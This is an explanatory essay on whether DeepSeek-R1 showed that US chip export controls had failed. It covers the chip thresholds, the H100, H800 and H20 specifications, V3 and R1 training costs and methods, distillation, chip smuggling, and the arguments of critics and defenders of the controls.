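# Did DeepSeek-R1 show that US chip export controls had failed?

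## The chips, the rules and what DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, chips that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that the United States banned from sale to China in October 2023.

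That ban was part of a wider set of export controls, which require companies to get a government licence to sell certain chips to China or forbid the sales altogether. The US government began restricting AI chips this way in October 2022, with the stated aim of holding back China's military modernisation. The reasoning was that advanced AI needs a lot of compute (computing power, usually counted in chips or chip-hours), which in turn needs advanced chips. R1 looked like a counterexample, but whether it was one depends on what the rules allowed when DeepSeek got its chips, what those chips could do, and how much work went into the model.

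### Two rules and three chips

A company that trains a large model spreads the arithmetic over thousands of chips. No single chip can hold the whole model, so the chips constantly pass partial results to one another, and slow links leave fast chips waiting. The first American rule took in both properties. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) (the bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls), a chip bound for China needed a licence if it met two conditions at once. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding both directions together, and it had a processing score of at least 4,800, where

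score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A chip scores exactly 4,800 if it does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial, so needing a licence came close to a ban.

Nvidia's leading AI chip, the H100, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, and its links carry 900 gigabytes a second. It exceeded both limits, and Nvidia could never legally sell it to China. But the rule covered only chips that exceeded both, so a chip with slow enough links could compute at any speed. Nvidia cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing speed the same, and legally sold the result to Chinese customers as the H800.

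It was also plainly not what the bureau had wanted. Officials believed that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a guide to the revised controls by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued on 17 October and effective a month later, changed the test. The bureau announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth", the link speed, as a criterion. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its score reached 4,800, whatever its link speed, or if its score reached 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. CSET interprets the density test as a way to stop Chinese buyers from assembling large numbers of smaller modern chips, without also restricting old data-centre products.

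The rules were milder for a tier below that, where exporters to China had to apply at least 25 days before shipping. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, this tier covered chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and so had the same score, more than three times the new limit, so legal sales ended. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a score of 2,368. The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. Both numbers are just under the thresholds for the milder tier. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could restore it in full, and it also added memory. The table gives Nvidia's published figures for the server versions of the three chips.

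| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Link speed (gigabytes a second, both directions) | 900 | 400 | 900 |

Arithmetic speed matters most for training, which consists largely of multiplications that the chips can do in large batches. The H800 is as fast as the H100 at this, while the H20 is 85% slower. Memory determines how many chips are needed to hold a model. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That fits in the memory of a server with eight H20s but not one with eight H100s.

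Memory bandwidth determines how well a chip handles deployment, which means running a finished model. A model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each token, so it can spend longer fetching than calculating. The H20 is very good for deployment, though poor for training, which is why its sale became a separate dispute in 2025. Link speed matters when one job runs across many chips, as all large training runs do, and it is the only row in which the H800 falls short of the H100.

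DeepSeek trained R1 on a version of the H100 with one limitation. Descriptions of its hardware as crippled fit the H20 much better, at least for training.

### What V3 cost

Nearly all the computing behind R1 went into V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which divides its parameters into many blocks, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text using a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and it gave the cost of the training.

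Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning of its answers took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Divided among 2,048 chips, the chip-hours come to 1,361 each, or just under 57 days.

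The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 this is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported pre-training hours, each chip would have had to sustain about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of the H800's 16-bit maximum, and DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that runs up to twice as fast. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and reaches a similar result, about 2.5 million chip-hours. These checks cannot prove that DeepSeek told the truth, but they remove the main reason for doubting the figure, which was that it seemed impossibly low.

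V3's reported training time seemed low next to that of American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model of about the same quality or slightly worse, which took 30.84 million H100 hours, eleven times as many as V3. Most of the gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek did not invent. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about one eleventh as many.

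That design requires a lot of communication between chips, though, which is where the H800 is limited. Each token has to travel to whichever chips hold the experts it needs. DeepSeek found that, without countermeasures, its chips would spend about as long communicating as computing. It put the usable bandwidth at 160 gigabytes a second between the eight chips in a server (the 400 in the table is a theoretical maximum that adds both directions) and 50 between servers. Its engineers therefore scheduled the communication for one batch of work to run during the computation for another, and let each token go to no more than four servers. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, solely for moving data, and saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model that depends especially heavily on the links inside a server.

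The export controls surely forced some of this ingenuity. But the slowest connection in DeepSeek's cluster was the one between servers, which the American rule had not affected. Nvidia's customers elsewhere commonly connected their H100 servers at the same 50 gigabytes a second per chip, so a company with H100s and a model like V3 would have had good reason to do some of the same work.

The $5.576 million is a final-run cost, meaning it covers only the last successful training run. DeepSeek said in the same paragraph that the number excluded "prior research and ablation experiments" (an ablation is a trial run in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributes). The number also excludes salaries, and it excludes the price of the hardware because the $2 is an assumed rent on a cluster that DeepSeek describes as its own. At $30,000 a chip, a round figure for this class of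 product, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, not counting buildings, networking or power. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total stock are far higher than 2,048.

DeepSeek tuned V3's answers using reasoning produced by an early model in the R1 series. That stage took only 5,000 chip-hours, partly because the hard part, producing the reasoning, was already done. DeepSeek did not say whether its total includes making that early model, another omission, which fewer people noticed.

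### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3, which had only been pre-trained. In this method, a model attempts a task, receives a reward for success, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure.

It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program then checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format. No human graded the reasoning and no example solutions showed the model how to reason. Each answer's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, came from comparing it with the other answers to the same question:

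advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Older methods train a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer will be. DeepSeek's method doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and compute.

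Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over its own working. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the V3 base model, trained it on a few thousand readable worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. It then trained the original V3 base on those solutions and about 200,000 other examples, including writing and factual questions, and finished with a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning.

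R1's results were very close to o1's on problems whose answers are easy to check. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a math contest, against 79.2% for o1, and its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 2,029 against o1's 2,061. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and by a wide margin on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek ran the tests on R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

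DeepSeek gave no cost for this work in January 2025. It first did so on 17 September, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating training examples took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. At the same $2 an hour, that comes to $202,000, $10,000 and $82,000, or $294,000 in all. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which matches the chip-hours in its table. Some accounts pair the full $294,000 with the 80 hours, but those hours account for only the $82,000 for R1 itself.

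The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Together the reported runs cost about $5.87 million, of which reinforcement learning accounts for only a twentieth. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had first tried the method on a smaller model using A100s, an older Nvidia chip covered by the October 2022 rule, but it did not say what that work cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed the H800s had reached DeepSeek before the restrictions took effect.

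### January 2025

The V3 report had been public for almost a month when R1 came out, but few people outside the field had paid it much attention until then. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's American store, and the $5.576 million figure was being widely quoted, usually as the cost of R1 and often as the cost of all of DeepSeek's work. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history.

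Investors sold because they feared that cheap models would threaten the dominance of AI leaders, including Nvidia, according to a later Reuters report in CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. If a few thousand chips were enough to train such a model, the world might need fewer of them. Washington had a different worry, because the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the best chips out of China and a Chinese company had nearly caught up anyway. Either the controls had not worked, or something about the chips, the dates or the costs made R1 a poor test of them.

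## The case that the controls had failed or backfired

Nine days after R1 came out, John Villasenor, a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in the Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. He reasoned that a company with plenty of chips has little reason to use them efficiently, because it can improve its models by adding more. DeepSeek's engineers did not have that option, so they worked on getting more out of each chip. In his view, the controls had pushed Chinese companies to learn something their American rivals had neglected. Villasenor also wrote that China would "inevitably" learn to make leading chips of its own, and would then have both the chips and the better methods.

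American Action Forum's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership* drew a milder lesson from R1, that progress in AI does not depend solely on the most powerful chips. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, the China technology specialist Jimmy Goodrich (2025) summarised Beijing's message as saying that the West could do whatever it wanted, because China was strong anyway. He added that Beijing hoped this story would deter further controls, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officials believed. The view that the controls had fallen short persisted into April 2026, when Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) conceded that they limit Chinese companies' compute but objected that they had not stopped DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors.

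These critics claim either that DeepSeek would have done about as well without the controls, or that the controls backfired and it would have done worse without them. The second claim is much harder to show. If the rules left DeepSeek with a third of the chips it would otherwise have bought, the shortage would have had to make its methods more than three times as efficient for the company to come out ahead. Even that would not have given China a lasting advantage over the United States, because DeepSeek published its methods. Goodrich expected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to use them on far larger clusters.

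Villasenor gives no date for his prediction about Chinese chips, and the date matters because the controls are meant to win time in the 2020s. If China gains an advantage only in the 2030s, that would not show the policy had failed. The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines, and according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, those restrictions have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking.

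Villasenor also complained that a black market already supplied controlled chips and that Chinese companies could rent chips in data centres abroad. Both complaints are about gaps in the controls, and a government can respond by tightening the controls or by dropping them. The US took years to restrict renting. Chinese companies have needed a licence to use large overseas clusters, meaning those equivalent to about 750 H100s or more, only since 19 November 2026, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and the new rule could delay the next flagship model of its competitor Z.AI into 2027. Villasenor was right that remote access weakened the controls, but if closing it off can delay a model, a shortage of chips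 was still holding Chinese companies back.

### Did scarcity make V3 efficient?

The best evidence for Villasenor's main argument comes from DeepSeek. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips. The company installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The paper also says that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient over the H800's reduced links. So the rules limited DeepSeek's cluster and changed how its engineers trained the model.

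Most of V3's savings came from other sources, though. The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in having slower links inside a server, so one test for each technique is whether full-speed links would have made it unnecessary.

| Technique in V3 | What it saves | Would full-speed links have made it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Training without tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Probably |
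| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | No |
| Communicating during computation | Waiting time | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Chip time and memory | No |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | No |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when running the model | No |

V3's four-server limit would have worked at least as well on H100s, so it does not appear to be a workaround for the H800. V3 sends each token to eight selected experts, which could sit on eight different servers and so require eight trips across the slow network. DeepSeek capped the number of servers at four, which cuts this to four trips at most. It sends one copy of the token to each server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. This works because links inside a server are faster than links between servers. On DeepSeek's cluster, the links inside a server carry 200 gigabytes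 a second in each direction, compared with 50 between servers. With H100s, the links inside a server would have carried 450, with the speed between servers still at 50.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, handles traffic between servers by overlapping communication with computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DualPipe also reduces the time chips spend idle when there is little communication to overlap.

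Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs as it generates text. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it does not have to calculate them again. V3 compresses these to about 70 kilobytes per token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The H800's memory is no worse than the H100's, so the American rule did not create the need to save memory.

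The 8-bit arithmetic speeds up an H100 as much as it does an H800. It was hard to get right because the chips keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up long lists of 8-bit products. In one test, DeepSeek found errors of almost 2%. Its engineers fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. Zhao and colleagues described the weakness as common to Nvidia's whole chip generation, which includes the H100.

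A looser version of Villasenor's argument survives these objections. Any company short of chips will look for savings everywhere, including in places the rules never touched. DeepSeek published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024 and its memory compression that May, with V3's predecessor, V2. Both came well after the first controls, so the timing fits. But the shortage that Zhao and colleagues described was not specifically Chinese. They contrasted DeepSeek with companies that had tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, including Alibaba and ByteDance, two Chinese companies under the same American rules. They named Mistral as a fellow startup without such resources, and Mistral is French and could buy as many H100s as it could afford. Much of DeepSeek's shortage therefore came from its small size.

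Dario Amodei rejected the scarcity argument in his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations and that the company did not have substantially fewer resources than American labs. The second claim is doubtful even on his own numbers. He relied on an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and guessed that the major American companies had up to two or three times as many, which would put DeepSeek at a considerable disadvantage.

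On the main cause, however, the technical record supports him. He found V3's memory compression and its use of mixture of experts most innovative, and neither has anything to do with slow links. American companies with plenty of chips were also finding large savings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after OpenAI's original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but a drop that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that rich companies don't bother with efficiency.

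### Do better algorithms make chips matter less?

The critics' argument does not depend on chip scarcity having caused the advances in algorithms. If a company can make up for missing chips with better algorithms, denying it chips achieves less, regardless of who invents the algorithms or why.

This argument gained support from Anthropic in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

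A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take at most about 30 times as much computing as V3 did. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, it would need about 81 million H800 hours, which a company with 20,000 H800s could complete in five and a half months. This would be a large but not impossible project for a big Chinese company that bought its chips while that was legal. If frontier models no longer need much more computing than this, the US cannot rely on the controls to prevent any particular training run.

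Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His position is consistent, because researchers find better algorithms largely by testing them, which requires chips. For example, to check that 8-bit arithmetic would not harm V3, DeepSeek trained 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model about the size of V2, each on roughly a trillion tokens. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, each version took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Together, the two runs used about 8% as much compute as V3's entire pre-training, for a single check of one technique. The famous $5.576 million figure does not include them.

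Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model of this relationship:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. With equally good researchers and a third of the compute, a company would progress at 0.33^0.45, or about 61%, of its competitor's speed. To keep up, it would need about two and a half times as much research labour. The exponents are rough, so these numbers are too. But as long as the exponent on compute is well above zero, a country that cannot buy enough chips will also tend to fall behind in algorithms.

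Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. Tom Davidson illustrated this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his example, mixture of experts might save only 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but make one of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Algorithms of this kind are most useful to whoever has the most chips.

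The design that made V3 cheap to train also made fast hardware more useful for running it. V3's experts sit on different chips, so how fast it can write depends on how fast those chips exchange data. Zhao and colleagues calculated a theoretical ceiling of 67 tokens per second with the network they had. With a rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which are far too powerful to sell to China under the 2023 rule, the ceiling would be about 1,200. Speed is especially valuable for a reasoning model like R1, because both its long answers and its reinforcement learning take huge numbers of tokens.

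The critics are right that better algorithms have weakened the link between how many chips a company has and how good its next model is. But chips still matter because they affect how quickly a company finds those algorithms and how well it can use them.

### How close have Chinese models stayed?

The simplest argument against the controls is that China narrowed the American lead in AI despite them. In February 2025, Goodrich said that American companies had thought they were two years ahead of China, but that the lead now looked more like three to six months. Amodei estimated a larger gap, putting V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

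Estimates of the gap had hardly changed by late 2026. The News International reported that in October, DeepSeek researchers internally estimated that their models were roughly three to six months behind the best American ones. This is DeepSeek's own estimate, with no stated benchmark, and a different test could well give a different number.

A lag of a few months after four years of controls is still embarrassing for anyone who expected the controls to keep China years behind. But the lag may understate how far behind China is. Tadepalli starts from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that research at Anthropic has accelerated over the past year. When the leaders move faster, the same number of months represents more progress. A short lag also cannot show that the controls had no effect, because Chinese companies might have caught up entirely without them.

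Another explanation for the short lag is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it as often as they like.

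Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American officials have an interest in blaming copying rather than their own controls, and people close to Chinese companies have an interest in crediting those companies' engineers.

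In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. That count does not measure how much the resulting models improved, and it does not show how R1 was trained. DeepSeek says R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, but that does not establish what text went into V3. Jingyue Hsiao of DIGITIMES reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that prominent US developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

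Distillation complicates the arguments on both sides. AsiaOne notes that it gives Chinese companies a way around the chip controls, which supports critics who call the controls ineffective. But it weakens Villasenor's argument that scarcity made engineers more inventive, because progress that relies on the outputs of American models is not home-grown. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Distillation also does not remove the need for advanced computing power.

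The only available estimate of how much distillation helps comes from the same DeepSeek researchers, who thought that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation completely. On that estimate, distillation saves them three to six months, which is large relative to their existing lag. Yet nine months is still less than half of the two-year lead that American companies had believed they had.

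## The case that R1 was no evidence of failure

Defenders of the controls made two separate claims about R1. One is that R1 was not a fair test, because DeepSeek had bought its chips legally, before the rules had much effect. The other is that the controls were already limiting what DeepSeek could do. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each weakens the other. The less the rules had affected DeepSeek by January 2025, the weaker R1 is as evidence about them, and the harder it is to argue that they were holding the company back.

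### Was V3 unusually cheap?

In his essay of 29 January 2025, Amodei started with the cost of V3. As the head of a competitor, he stood to gain from making DeepSeek look ordinary and from keeping chips away from it, but he also knew what such models cost to train. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models of the previous year, and he put that difference at a factor of two in training cost, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek. On these figures, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those American models, even without a breakthrough.

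Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Suppose it was $40 million, a purely illustrative figure:

$40 million ÷ 4 (a year of progress) ÷ 2 (a weaker model) = $5 million.

DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for V3, slightly more than the trend predicts. This comparison depends heavily on what Sonnet cost. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was expensive for its time, and if it cost $80 million, V3 was well ahead of the trend. Amodei's verdict that V3 was on trend "at best" implies that Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million. The comparison depends less on the assumed rate of progress. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the trend predicts a cost of about $7 million, and V3's reported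 cost was a fifth lower.

So V3 was probably not a breakthrough that would make chips unimportant. But the calculation does not show that the controls worked, because a company subject to American restrictions still kept up with the trend. Amodei himself thought it significant that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese.

He was less impressed by R1. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and that for a while several companies could reach the same level. He guessed correctly that turning V3 into R1 had been very cheap. DeepSeek disclosed eight months later that it had cost $294,000.

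### What chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek almost certainly had many more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen's paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SemiAnalysis put the rest at 30,000 H20s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which used some of them for trading.

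The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and commentators often garbled it. Amodei had spoken in interviews of 50,000 H100s and corrected himself in the essay. The difference is large, because an H20 does only about 15% as much training arithmetic as an H100:

10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100 equivalents.

Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If he was right, and most of the American companies' chips were H100s, they had four to six times as much computing power for training as DeepSeek.

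He also took the mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. This argument is only partly convincing. The H800s are weak evidence, because they were nearly as good as H100s and legal at the time. According to CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy H800s. The H20s are better evidence, since nobody would choose them for training if H100s were on sale, but a company that mainly wanted to run models might well choose them. If DeepSeek had any H100s, someone must have smuggled them, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

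DeepSeek could have built R1 without smuggled chips. V3's design suits the H800, and Amodei thought that Nvidia had probably shipped DeepSeek's H800s before the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, said that Nvidia also helped DeepSeek make good use of the chips. If Amodei and Moolenaar are both right, R1 came from chips that Nvidia had legally sold to DeepSeek and then helped it use, so R1 is a poor test of what happens when China cannot buy them.

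DeepSeek may have used banned chips for its later models. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said that the company was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia called the smuggling claims far-fetched (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). Two months later, an unnamed US official also said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells and that the chips were at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Herald. In Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, argued that the reliance on smuggled chips showed how few good ones China could make. If the reports are true, enforcement failed to keep some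 banned chips from DeepSeek. But companies don't usually smuggle what they can get in other ways, so the reports also suggest that the controls were limiting DeepSeek's access to chips by then.

### Could smuggling close the gap?

Amodei doubted that the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that number did not much worry him. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026–2027 and would need millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have those chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time, and they could use it to build still better AI and extend their lead. Controls mattered in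 this forecast because smuggling has limits. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is harder still.

Smuggling has since grown well beyond the $1 billion that Amodei thought possible to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips in about three months of 2025, and a criminal case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. At a rough 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, this would be 750,000 to a million chips. If that estimate is close to right, the chips would be worth $15 billion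 to $20 billion at the price Amodei's figures imply, about $20,000 each.

His claim about the overall balance had better support. Senate testimony by Feith (2026) cites an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against at most 160,000 from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Even a million smuggled chips, many of them older and slower, would leave China far behind. But an enormous advantage in chips has so far given American companies a lead of months, rather than making them the only ones with the strongest kind of model. The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still come true.

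### Why the effect would come late

Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at RAND, and Sihao Huang, who had written about Chinese AI governance, made a more detailed case in the same week as Amodei. They argued that real limits on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was premature to call them ineffective fifteen months later. A ban on sales does not remove chips already installed, and Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the ban. American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. The controls would be tested when Chinese companies needed to expand or replace their data centres.

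A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. The H100 does training arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and Nvidia's B200, which was just reaching data centres when R1 came out, does it about 15 times as fast. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the controls, wrote that a new generation takes two to three years to develop and deliver, so the range of chips China could not buy would keep growing.

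An earlier ban on the H800 would have made V3 harder to train, as RAND pointed out, because DeepSeek would have had to use H20s. On 2,048 of them, the 57-day run would have taken about 380 days. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s, which it could probably have bought legally, since Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia made more than a million in nine months. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before there were any controls. At a third of their maximum speed, these could have done the arithmetic for V3's pre-training in about 37 days, although their smaller memory and lack of an 8-bit mode would have made the real job slower. A better rule in 2022 would therefore have made V3 more expensive but might not have prevented it.

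Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025) that the controls were always unlikely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score. Export rules cannot contain knowledge, such as the methods behind R1, but they could deny China enough computing power to offer AI to millions or billions of people. Unlike the argument from delay, this one would apply even if the controls had been prompt and perfectly enforced. Ball also expected much less of the controls than Amodei, who hoped they would keep the most powerful models out of China altogether. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) concluded that R1 had cast doubt on the hope of stopping China from training any highly capable model, but not on the more realistic aim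 of slowing the spread of AI through its economy and military.

### Who gains from efficiency?

Critics said that DeepSeek's methods made chips matter less. Heim and Huang replied that greater efficiency has both an "access effect", which lets a company with few chips reach a level of capability that used to require many, and a "performance effect", which lets a company with many chips build better models.

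In a hypothetical example Amodei used to explain scaling, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. If a new method then doubles what every dollar buys, both models gain about 6 points, reaching 46% and 66%. The company with the smaller budget can do more than before, but it is still 20 points behind. Efficiency gains therefore undermine a policy meant to keep China below some fixed level of ability, but leave a policy meant to preserve a lead mostly intact. Heim and Huang accepted the first point, writing that AI capabilities would inevitably spread and that controls could only buy time, which governments should use to prepare.

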